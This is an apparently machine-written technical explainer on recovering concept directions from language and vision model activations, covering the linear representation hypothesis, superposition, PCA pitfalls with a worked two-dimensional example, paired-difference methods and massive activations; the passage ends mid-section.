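# Recovering Concept Directions from Neural Network Activations with Dimensionality Reduction and Dictionary Learning

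## Activations, concept directions and what it means to recover one

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing a list of numbers through a series of layers. Training determines how each layer transforms the list, and nobody decides in advance what any number should mean. Researchers have nonetheless found that in many networks a concept, such as the sentiment of a film review or the language of a text, corresponds to a direction. When the concept is present, the whole list shifts in roughly the same way, whatever else the input contains. Someone who knows the direction can measure how strongly the concept is present in a new input, or push the network's output towards that concept.

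The directions are not labeled, so researchers have to estimate them from recorded activations. Their main tools are principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most; comparisons between inputs with and without the concept; and sparse dictionaries, which are large sets of directions that can rebuild each activation vector using only a few at a time. All of these can give poor estimates when something unrelated to the concept varies more than the concept does. Removing that other variation sometimes improves the estimate and sometimes makes it worse.

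### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a network computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word), one image patch or one whole text. An activation with *d* entries is a point in a *d*-dimensional space called the activation space. In a typical language model, *d* is in the thousands.

Most language models are transformers, whose layers have an additive structure, described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms each position separately. Each module takes the residual stream as input and adds its output to it. Leaving aside some rescaling,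 the residual stream at any layer is therefore the initial encoding plus the sum of all module outputs up to that point.

This arrangement doesn't make the individual entries of the residual stream special. If we rotated the whole space and applied the reverse rotation in the weights that read from it, the network would compute exactly the same outputs from different numbers. We therefore have to look for meaningful directions rather than meaningful entries. Inside an MLP, individual entries (neurons) are special because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. A neuron sometimes responds to one recognisable thing, but often it responds to several unrelated things.

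The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If one vector has length 1, the dot product measures how far the other extends along it, and multiplying the unit vector by this number gives the other vector's projection onto it. Subtracting the projection, or "projecting out" the direction, leaves a vector at right angles to that direction. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the variance of activations along a direction is the variance of their dot products with a unit vector in that direction. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive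 when they tend to rise together. The covariance matrix lists the covariances between all pairs of activation entries, and it is enough to calculate the variance along any direction.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent single words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Adding a single gender vector to "king" would therefore give a vector close to "queen". How often this arithmetic works depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in the tests its makers reported, but under 30% in a larger benchmark.

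The modern formulation is due to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They proposed that networks represent properties of the input, which they call features, as directions in activation space. If several features are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

activation ≈ (strength of feature 1) × (direction 1) + (strength of feature 2) × (direction 2) + …

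Only the representation of the result is linear. Detecting sarcasm in a paragraph may take a very complicated computation, but the network then represents the result by shifting its activations along a line. Elhage and colleagues gave a practical reason to expect this. A layer typically begins with a linear function, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step.

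Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and they complain, with some justice, that many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it. The strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, is false. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because finding a feature that is not a direction does not contradict it. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the model, layer, feature and data used to test each claim.

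Whether researchers find a concept direction can depend on exactly which feature they look for. Nanda and colleagues took a network trained on move records of the board game Othello and fitted probes, simple linear classifiers that predict a property from activations. Probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for the current player's pieces versus the opponent's reached 99%. The network stored the board along directions for "mine" and "yours", so a researcher who looked only for "black" would have wrongly concluded that the board was not represented linearly. Frequency in the training data also seems to matter. Merullo and colleagues found linear structure for relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

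For the purpose of finding directions the weak form is all one needs, provided it holds for the concept in hand.

### Superposition

At most *d* directions in a *d*-dimensional space can all be at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues showed how the extra concepts can fit by training a small artificial network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five were usually active, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

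Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. High-dimensional spaces make this easier because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the dimension. Superposition causes interference. The dot product of an activation with one feature's direction gives that feature's strength plus a share of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. These shares stay small if few features are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many neurons a layer needs when at most *k* of *m* features are active on any input. To read every feature with a linear probe, the layer needs a number of neurons that grows nearly as *k*² and only as the logarithm of *m*. Nonlinear decoding reduces the *k*² to *k*. In both cases, the layer can store a very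 large number of features as long as few are active together.

It is less certain that large language models use superposition. Superposition would produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but such neurons also appear when a network stores a few features at right angles to each other and rotates them away from the neuron axes. Barez and colleagues therefore treat superposition as a hypothesis with supporting evidence. Overlap matters for finding concept directions because, when two directions are not at right angles, variation in one concept affects measurements of the other.

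### What counts as the direction of a concept

A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which activations shift when the concept is present. The most direct way to look for one is to run the network on two inputs that differ only in the concept and subtract one input's activations from the other's. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that a single pair is ambiguous. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. Averaging over many varied pairs cancels the accidental differences if they vary from pair to pair.

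The word "direction" is also ambiguous, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. It can mean the displacement of activations when the concept appears, the weights of a probe used to read the concept off, or an element of a dictionary. Each is a list of *d* numbers, but they are not interchangeable because they behave differently when the units of the space change. Doubling every activation doubles the displacement, but the probe weights must halve to give the same reading. Methods also differ in how they respond to such changes. Stretching the activation space along one axis stretches the difference between two group averages in the same way, but it can change which direction has the greatest variance.

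Garg and colleagues illustrate the gap between displacement and probe with two concepts, "cat" and "happy", whose displacements overlap. A probe can still detect "cat" perfectly if it is at right angles to the displacement for "happy", but this tilts it away from the displacement for "cat". So a perfect probe for a concept may point in a different direction from the one along which the network writes that concept. From here on, "concept direction" means the displacement.

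### Recovery and how to judge it

Recovering a concept direction means finding a direction close to the one the network uses for a concept chosen beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish this from discovery by whether the concept is an input or an output. The concept is an input when the task is to detect whether a text mentions dogs or to make a model less sycophantic, and an output when the task is to find which concepts predict a headline's popularity. A method may be good at one kind of task and mediocre at the other. PCA and sparse dictionaries search for structure without being given a concept, so they are by design tools for discovery. Using them for recovery takes the extra step of deciding which of the directions they return matches the chosen concept.

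Closeness is easy to measure with artificial activations. A researcher chooses the directions, generates activations from them, runs the method and computes the cosine between each estimate and the true direction. In a trained network there are no known directions to compare with. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore grade claims about features by strength. Three of these claims matter most here, and evidence for one does not automatically support another: that a decoder can read the feature from the activations, that a method has identified the feature's actual direction, and that intervening on the feature changes the network's behaviour in the way claimed.

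The usual measure of readability is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose we score 100 sad texts and 100 neutral ones by the dot product of each text's activation with a candidate direction for sadness. There are 10,000 ways to pair a sad text with a neutral one, and if the sad text scores higher in 9,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't require a threshold. A high AUROC shows that the direction detects the concept on those texts, but not that it is the displacement, as the cat and happy example shows.

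Steering tests how a direction affects behaviour by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs and observing how the output changes. When Anthropic researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers turned towards the bridge. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the direction is the concept's only representation. Barez and colleagues note that a language model may represent refusal in several layers and components at once, even though one direction is enough to steer it.

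Contaminated estimates are a particular worry in real models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that even if a concept has a direction, the estimate may also pick up other factors that happened to occur alongside the concept in the examples. Its experiments therefore use a synthetic setting as well as real models, because only in the synthetic setting can one see exactly which other factors the estimate picked up.

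### A small example with a known answer

The same difficulty fits into two dimensions. Let each activation be

**a** = *y* **v** + 10 *n* **u** + noise

Here *y* is the concept, say sadness. It is +1 if a text is sad and −1 if it is not, each equally often. The unit vector **v** = (0.3, 0.954) is the planted concept direction, which a method should recover. The number *n* is a nuisance, meaning variation unrelated to the concept sought, such as the length of the text. It follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), independently of *y*, and moves the activation along the unit vector **u** = (1, 0). The factor 10 makes its influence much larger than the concept's. The noise stands for everything else, and has mean 0 and variance 1 in each of the two coordinates. Which variable is the nuisance depends on the question. For someone studying text length, **u** would be the direction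 to recover and sadness would be the nuisance.

The cosine between **u** and **v** is 0.3, so they are about 73 degrees apart. Two directions in two dimensions are not strictly in superposition, but they overlap as directions in superposition do. This overlap makes the example useful because removing one direction affects the other, which would not happen if they were at right angles.

A sad text with *n* = 0.5 and noise (0.2, −0.4) has the activation (5.5, 0.554). If the text were not sad and everything else stayed the same, the activation would be (4.9, −1.354), a shift of length 2 along **v**. If the text stayed sad and only the nuisance changed, from 0.5 to −1, the activation would be (−9.5, 0.554), 15 units from the original. A researcher who plotted a thousand such points without knowing **v** or **u** would see a long horizontal streak.

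## Principal component analysis and the assumption that variance marks the concept

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most. Its main appeal is that it needs no labels. Barez and colleagues trace the method to Pearson in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933. They also mention an early use on network internals by Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to follow how they changed as the network processed a sentence word by word.

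### The procedure

Start with *N* activations **a**₁, …, **a**ₙ, each a vector of *d* numbers.

1. Centre the data: compute the mean activation **m** and subtract it from every activation.
2. Form the covariance matrix *C*, the average of (**a**ᵢ − **m**)(**a**ᵢ − **m**)ᵀ over all the activations. It has *d* rows and *d* columns.
3. Find the eigenvectors of *C*. These are the directions **w** that *C* stretches without turning, so that *C***w** = λ**w**. The number λ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the data along **w**. Order the eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest and call them PC1, PC2 and so on.
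4. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of them all. The result is the share of the variance that each component explains.

The eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, so any unit vector is a weighted sum of them, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The variance along that vector is the average of the eigenvalues, weighted by those squares. This average can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, which is the variance along PC1, so PC1 is the direction of greatest variance. PC2 has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to PC1, PC3 has the greatest among those at right angles to both, and so on.

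In the running example, the concept, the nuisance and the noise are independent, so their covariance matrices simply add up:

*C* = **vv**ᵀ + 100 **uu**ᵀ + *I*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which represents noise of variance 1 in every direction. The sum has 101.09 and 1.91 on its diagonal and 0.29 off it. Its eigenvalues are also 101.09 and 1.91 to two decimals, so PC1 explains 98% of the variance. PC1 is (1.000, 0.003), a sixth of a degree from the nuisance direction **u**. Its cosine with the concept direction **v** is 0.30, the same as **u**'s. Using position along PC1 to distinguish sad texts from the others would give an AUROC of 0.52.

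PC2 does much better, with a cosine of 0.95. This is easy to see because the example has only two components and a known answer. In a language model, the concept could sit mainly in the fortieth component or be spread over a hundred, and the eigenvalues don't indicate which components to examine. *Representation Learning* (2012) states in its definition of PCA that the resulting features are decorrelated, but this doesn't help, because sadness contributes to both PC1 and PC2 here even though their scores are uncorrelated.

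### Three premises

Anyone who treats PC1 as a concept direction assumes that the concept varies in the data, that it varies more than anything else does, and that its direction is orthogonal to the other large sources of variation.

The first premise is easy to satisfy by collecting texts with and without the concept. If every text were sad, *y* would be constant, and step 1 would subtract **v** along with the rest of the mean. The covariance matrix would then contain no information about sadness, however strongly the network represented it.

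The second premise does most of the work. We can test it in the example by replacing the factor 10 in front of the nuisance with other values:

| Nuisance strength | Variance explained by PC1 | Cosine of PC1 with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.996 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.30 |

When the nuisance is half as strong as the concept, PC1 is within about five degrees of the concept direction. When the nuisance is twice as strong, PC1 points almost entirely along the nuisance. The middle column shows that PC1 explains the most variance in the same case where it estimates the concept worst. A large share of explained variance therefore shows that one direction dominates the data, but not whether that direction is the concept.

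The noise term doesn't change the eigenvectors in any of these rows, because it adds the same variance in every direction. PCA has trouble with noise that varies more in some directions than in others, which *PCA++* (Wu, Sun and Yang, 2025) calls structured background noise. According to *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), PCA isolates correctness if it drives most of the variation between correct and incorrect programs, but if length or formatting dominates, the correctness signal lies along one of the components that PCA discards.

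Rescaling every entry of the activation to have variance 1 before running PCA prevents any entry from dominating, but PCA still gives a bad answer in the example. The eigenvalues become 1.02 and 0.98, and PC1 becomes the diagonal, halfway between the two axes. After rescaling, PC1 is the diagonal for any two positively correlated entries, regardless of what they represent.

The third premise matters even when the nuisance is easy to recognise. Suppose we know that PC1 is text length and move on to PC2. If **u** and **v** were orthogonal, PC2 would be exactly **v**. But they are 73 degrees apart, and PCA returns only orthogonal directions, so PC2 is 18 degrees away from **v**. More data would not close this gap. If the concept and the nuisance were equally strong, PC1 would lie halfway between them. In a network that uses superposition, the third premise will usually be false to some degree.

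PCA alone cannot check any of this, since the covariance matrix doesn't show which variation belongs to which concept. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) argue that steering methods relying on such second-order information likewise capture the dominant directions of variation without distinguishing target from nuisance.

### Signs, near-ties and small samples

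Even when all three premises hold, three practical problems remain.

If **w** is an eigenvector, so is −**w**, and PCA does not determine which one points toward the concept. The wrong sign turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, and steering with it pushes the model away from the concept. Although PCA is described as unsupervised, researchers therefore need a few labelled examples to choose the sign. The steering framework *EasySteer* (2025) compares the average projections of the positive and negative examples and reverses the vector if the negative average is higher. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the sign at each layer by majority vote over labelled examples.

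The second problem arises when two eigenvalues are close. If they were exactly equal, every direction in the plane of the two eigenvectors would have the same variance, and any perpendicular pair in that plane would be as good as any other. Near-ties are almost as bad, because small accidents of sampling decide the outcome. For roughly normal data, a textbook approximation gives the typical angle, in radians, by which sampling error tilts one component towards another:

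tilt ≈ √(λ₁λ₂) / (|λ₁ − λ₂| √*N*)

With 100 texts and equal strengths for concept and nuisance, the eigenvalues are 2.3 and 1.7 and the tilt is about 19 degrees. With the original factor of 10, the tilt is under one degree, so PC1 is extremely stable and a researcher who repeated the analysis on fresh texts would find the same wrong direction. Stability across samples is worth checking, but it can't show that a component is the concept.

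Software can add further instability. *Two bugs in repeng*, a blog post by bamdad, describes a problem in repeng, an open-source library for making steering vectors. For networks with wide layers, the library's PCA routine switched to a faster randomised algorithm with no fixed seed, so identical inputs gave a different vector on every run. The differences would go unnoticed for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine between runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. An exact algorithm removes this variation but not the sampling error.

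The third problem is the number of examples. After centring, *N* points span at most *N* − 1 dimensions, so PCA on a hundred texts can find directions in at most 99 dimensions of a space that has thousands. *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) typically used between 5 and 128 pairs of texts. It reports that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average, and attributes this to random samples whose texts happened to differ in some superficial feature that PC1 then captured. In a test of truthfulness with randomly drawn training texts, accuracy had a standard deviation of around four percentage points across trials.

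### PCA on paired differences

Zou and colleagues try to make the second premise true by design. They use a template to ask the model about the concept in each text, for example how much happiness a scenario contains, and record the activation at the last token. They then pair the texts, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, rescale the differences and run PCA on them. They call PC1 of the differences the reading vector.

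Subtraction removes whatever the two members of a pair have in common. In the running example, if both texts have the same length, the nuisance term cancels and leaves only the concept and noise. Zou and colleagues found that pairing can give better results when the two texts differ only in the target concept.

By default, however, Zou and colleagues pair texts at random and use no labels. Apart from the effect of rescaling the differences, this gives the same PC1 as no pairing. The difference between two independent activations has exactly twice the covariance of a single activation, and doubling a matrix doubles its eigenvalues without changing its eigenvectors. In the example, the cosine is again 0.30. Zou and colleagues say that random pairs often work well in practice. If so, the template is probably the reason. It puts a question about the concept immediately before the token where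 the activation is recorded, which should make the concept vary more there than in ordinary text.

### How centring can delete the concept

Careful pairing causes a different problem. Suppose we match every sad text with a non-sad text of the same length and always subtract the non-sad text's activation from the sad text's. Each difference is then 2**v** plus noise, and the mean difference is 2**v**. Step 1 of PCA subtracts this mean, leaving only noise with the same variance in every direction, so the direction of PC1 is random.

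*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes the limiting case, in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The differences then have no variance, so PC1 is undefined, but their average recovers the vector perfectly. The first premise fails again here because the concept varies between the two texts in a pair but not from one difference to the next.

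The remedy is to reverse the order of subtraction in a randomly chosen half of the pairs. Half of the differences are then close to 2**v** and half close to −2**v**, the mean is about zero, and centring has nothing to remove. The covariance matrix of the differences becomes

4 **vv**ᵀ + 2 *I*

with eigenvalues 6 and 2, and PC1 is exactly **v**. Reversing a difference **d** has no effect on the product **dd**ᵀ from which the matrix is built, since the two minus signs cancel. Only the mean changes. Random sign flips are therefore a roundabout way of running PCA without centring, and leaving out step 1 gives the same result.

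When Zou and colleagues look for what they call functions, such as lying, they multiply every second difference by −1, because one text in each pair always comes from an instruction to perform the function and the other from a reference instruction. For concepts, they don't need this flip because their random pairs already come in both orders. *EasySteer* offers two variants of paired PCA. One subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, so every half-difference appears once with each sign and the mean is exactly zero. The other runs PCA directly on the positive-minus-negative differences, and it loses the average shift if the PCA routine centres its input, as standard routines do. Xenos and colleagues avoid this problem in their version of Zou and colleagues' method by subtracting the mean of the negative examples from each positive one, with no further centring.

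Im and Li tested paired PCA on Llama-7B-Chat and found that it did far worse than the difference of means on most behaviours. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the positive and negative answers varied along a direction nearly at right angles to the one PCA returned. But their formula always subtracts in the same order, and their example assumes centring. If their code follows the formula, some of the deficit comes from deleting the mean difference, and the version with alternating signs might have done better. PCA on the activations themselves did about equally badly, though, and it can't have this error as long as the data include both kinds of answer. So it's unlikely that the deleted mean explains the whole deficit.

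The other bug in bamdad's post is an extreme case of the same error. A natural way to build a vector for one concept is to pair a fixed positive prompt, such as a request to talk about oceans, with prompts about many unrelated words. Every difference is then the same ocean activation minus a different baseline activation. The mean difference contains the concept, so centring removes the concept and leaves only the variation among the baseline words. At every layer, the direction that repeng returned had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with PC1 of the negative prompts alone. When bamdad computed the direction separately on two halves of the data, agreement was between 0.1 and 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the difference of means.

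bamdad makes this claim only for a fixed positive prompt and does not criticise the library's usual procedure, in which both prompts vary. The usual procedure can work despite centring because, if some pairs shift the activation much further along **v** than others, the differences still vary along **v** after their mean is subtracted, and PC1 can capture that variation. The result then depends on how unevenly the examples express the concept, which is an odd thing to rely on.

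Sign flips bring the concept back into the covariance matrix, but other sources of variance can still outweigh it. If we pair sad and non-sad texts without matching their lengths, and flip half the signs, the matrix is 4**vv**ᵀ + 200**uu**ᵀ + 2*I*. PC1 again follows the nuisance direction, and its cosine with the concept direction is 0.31. Similarly, in the oceans example, the restored shift would determine PC1 only if its squared length exceeded the largest variance among the baseline words.

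### PCA on a table of concept vectors

PCA can also be applied after another method has found a vector for each of many concepts. Each row of the data then represents a concept instead of a text, and PC1 is the direction along which the concepts differ most. Used this way, PCA finds a direction without a target concept chosen in advance.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each emotion's vector was its average activation over stories about that emotion minus the average over all emotions, with some further cleaning. PC1 explained about 27% of the variance among the vectors and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Psychologists call this axis valence. Standard accounts of human feeling treat valence and arousal, the intensity of an emotion, as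 the two main dimensions. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of human ratings, position on PC1 correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.81, and PC2 with rated arousal at 0.66.

The assumption that variance marks the concept is much safer here than for raw activations. Each emotion's stories cover the same 100 topics, so differences between topics largely average out before PCA, and most of the remaining variance comes from emotion. The result still depends on the list of words. Including ten synonyms for fear amounts to counting fear ten times, because words like "afraid" and "scared" have almost identical vectors.

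*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model not trained as an assistant. It used the same 171 words and 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. At layer 31 of 46, PC1 explained 26.7% of the variance, PC2 13.4% and PC3 11.6%. PC1 had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of valence, and PC2 had a correlation of 0.67 with ratings of arousal. The correlations of PC1 with arousal and PC2 with valence were close to zero.

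The arousal figure is marginally higher than the one for Claude, but Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. He required each axis to hold up across different sets of emotions and different layers, and arousal failed both tests while valence passed them. When he ran PCA on only the 45 emotions with human ratings, arousal no longer lined up with PC2. Across layers, its correlation with PC2 under a fixed sign convention was 0.44 at layer 16 and −0.38 at layer 25, and became reliably positive only from layer 27 onwards.

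The nearly equal eigenvalues of PC2 and PC3 explain much of this. For 171 vectors, the approximation above gives a typical tilt of about 31 degrees between PC2 and PC3, compared with 6 degrees between PC1 and PC2. For 45 vectors with the same eigenvalues, it gives 60 degrees between PC2 and PC3, so the data hardly determine PC2. The calculation is rough because the emotion words are not a random sample, but Hollowell's measurements fit it. At layer 26, PC2 alone correlated with arousal at only 0.41, while the best combination of PC2 and PC3 reached 0.71. At layer 31, the figures were 0.67 and 0.75. Sofroniew and colleagues had also described arousal in Claude as a mixture of the second and third components that changes with the layer. In both models, the plane spanned by the two components holds information about arousal, but the identification of arousal with PC2 does not replicate.

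The valence results are another reason not to judge a component by its share of the variance. In layers 12 to 21 of Gemma, PC1 explained 35% of the variance on average and correlated with human pleasantness ratings at 0.48. In layers 27 to 34 it explained less of the variance, 27%, but the correlation rose to 0.74. Part of the valence axis is already present in Gemma's fixed token embeddings, the lists of numbers that go into the first layer. When Hollowell built the same vectors from these embeddings, PC1 correlated with pleasantness at 0.48. For arousal the figure was 0.18. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected something like this and presented their axes as a sanity check on the emotion vectors.

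## What the highest-variance components of a network contain

In large language models, the direction of greatest variance often reflects a few tokens rather than what the text is about. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured the middle layers of ten models and found that the first principal component explained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. A concept like sadness explains much less. Researchers have identified several sources of such dominant components, and most are easy to test for.

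### Massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream, often thousands of times the typical size. They appear at only a few tokens, almost always the first token of the text or a delimiter such as a full stop or newline. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise in Llama and Qwen models.

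1. Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself. Attention then applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector towards a particular trigger direction. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers and end up near the same direction.
2. In one or two early layers, the MLP multiplies pairs of linear readings of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. For a few output entries the gain is enormous, and they all share the trigger direction. A token that lines up with it sets off all these entries at once, in nearly fixed ratios.
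3. The residual stream carries the values through the middle layers, because later modules add amounts two or three orders of magnitude smaller. Near the end of the network, a module adds almost the same values with the opposite sign and cancels them.

In each of seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a massive activation when placed first, so the identity of the first token hardly matters. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) locates the jump in activation size in one layer, after which the direction stays stable. Sun and colleagues found two such layers in Qwen 2.5 7B, so a single layer seems to be usual but not universal.

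Massive activations often occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention from many heads (the parallel units of an attention module) regardless of the tokens' meaning. The network rescales each vector to a standard length before attention, so a vector with a few very large entries becomes nearly the same whichever token it came from. This gives a head a fixed target for attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

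However, the sinks don't depend on the massive activations. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra rescaling step after each module, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520. The rate of attention sinks barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%, and the model predicted text slightly better. Massive activations are therefore a side effect of a common design. But a trained network can come to rely on them. Delisle and Tan cite work by Yu and colleagues in which removing single weights that generate massive activations severely degraded a language model.

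Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one very long vector forces a dominant direction. Stack the activations of one text as the rows of a matrix. Let *M* be the squared length of the first row and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let α be the average squared cosine between the other rows and the first, weighted by their squared lengths. Along the direction of the first row, the squared projections of all the rows add up to *M* + α*R*. The squared largest singular value, σ₁², is the greatest total that any direction can reach, so

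σ₁² ≥ *M* + α*R*

Suppose a text has 128 tokens and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, a ratio at the low end of those Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report. Even with α = 0, one direction holds at least 10,000/10,127, or 98.7%, of the total squared length. The theorem concerns uncentred data, whereas PCA subtracts the mean first. Centring changes little, because a single token in 128 moves the mean less than 1% of the way towards itself. If the other vectors average out to about zero, the share after centring is still 98.7%.

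Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues supported the theorem with an intervention in LLaMA3 8B, deleting the first MLP's output at the first token only. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the variation in the middle layers no longer collapsed onto one direction. The attention sinks also vanished, which seems to conflict with the retrained models of Sun and colleagues. But the two tests are different, because a network trained without the mechanism could learn a substitute for it.

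*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) had earlier described these outliers as "rogue dimensions", a few entries that dominate the cosine similarity between activations. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older language models, the average cosine similarity between the activations of two tokens in first position was above 0.99. For tokens elsewhere, it was 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa. The rogue entries responded especially to the first position and to full stops, where massive activations also occur.

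An outlier entry that is large and constant across all tokens inflates every cosine, but it doesn't affect PCA, which subtracts the mean first. An outlier entry dominates PC1 only if it is large at some tokens and small at others.

### Vector length and word frequency

Differences in vector length can dominate PC1 even when all the activations come from the same position in the prompt. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B 85 short statements, some coherent and others contradictory or paradoxical, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. At layer 12, PC1 explained 92.2% of the variance, and its scores had a 0.99995 correlation with the lengths of the activation vectors. After Lee scaled every vector to length 1, PC1 explained 26.1%. Activations that point in roughly the same direction but differ in length lie roughly along a ray from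 the origin, so PC1 points along that ray.

A linear probe at that layer could still separate coherent from incoherent statements, with a balanced accuracy of 0.69 on cases it hadn't seen, where chance is 0.5. Accuracy reached 0.79 at layer 18. Plots of the first two components showed no such separation.

How often something appears in the training data can also affect the size of its representation. Sun and colleagues found that the few vocabulary items that did not produce a massive activation at the start of the input were mostly rare characters, whose embeddings were still close to their initial values, probably because training had seldom updated them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested frequency directly by training small networks to report several independent features of their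 input. Features present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks reported both kinds perfectly.

### Position, text length, format and topic

In some vision networks, the highest-variance components mostly encode position across the whole image. Masked-image models learn by filling in hidden patches, so they have to represent both where each patch is and what it shows. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026) ran PCA on the patch activations of eight models. In the six trained at least partly on masked images, leading components separated left from right and top from bottom. The other two, DINO and DeiT3, lacked this pattern.

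Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues tested whether these components ignored content by comparing their responses to real photographs and to synthetic noise images. In every masked-image model, the responses of the left–right and top–bottom components changed least. This was true even in DINOv3, which encodes position inside the attention module instead of adding a position vector to each patch. The training task is therefore a more likely cause than the position encoding.

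A single vision network can contain more than one such nuisance. In a middle layer of DINOv2, one of the same masked-image models, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 explained 96.2% of the variance because a few patches had very long vectors. Adding registers, which are spare tokens where the network can store such values, reduced PC1's share to about 4%.

Averaging activations over tokens can produce a component that tracks text length. Suppose we represent each text by the mean of its token activations, and the first token has a massive activation of size 100 along some direction. That token contributes 2 to the mean of a 50-token text and 0.5 to the mean of a 200-token text. The means therefore vary with length along that direction, even if no layer represents length. Dropping the first token before averaging removes this effect, but researchers often don't report whether they did this.

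Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined how language models are scored on how well a direction separates tests from ordinary use. Unstated choices, such as which layers to search and which tokens to drop, together accounted for an estimated 27.5% of the variance in the score, an order of magnitude more than the differences between the models.

Noël also measured the effect of format. He built 36 directions for "this is a test" by wrapping identical task texts in different framings and taking differences of means. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the texts, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. The wording around the text contributed more to the direction than the concept the wordings shared.

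Texts on one topic share vocabulary and many associated concepts, so they tend to form clusters. In an experiment with encyclopedia entries, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues saw entries about companies separate from the rest in the first three components (*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, 2023). The language of a text is another large source of variation, and is easy to label and remove.

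### Why variance is not importance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann tested whether a network devotes the most variance to the features it uses most. They trained a small network to report two features of a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and they had the same role because each determined one output.

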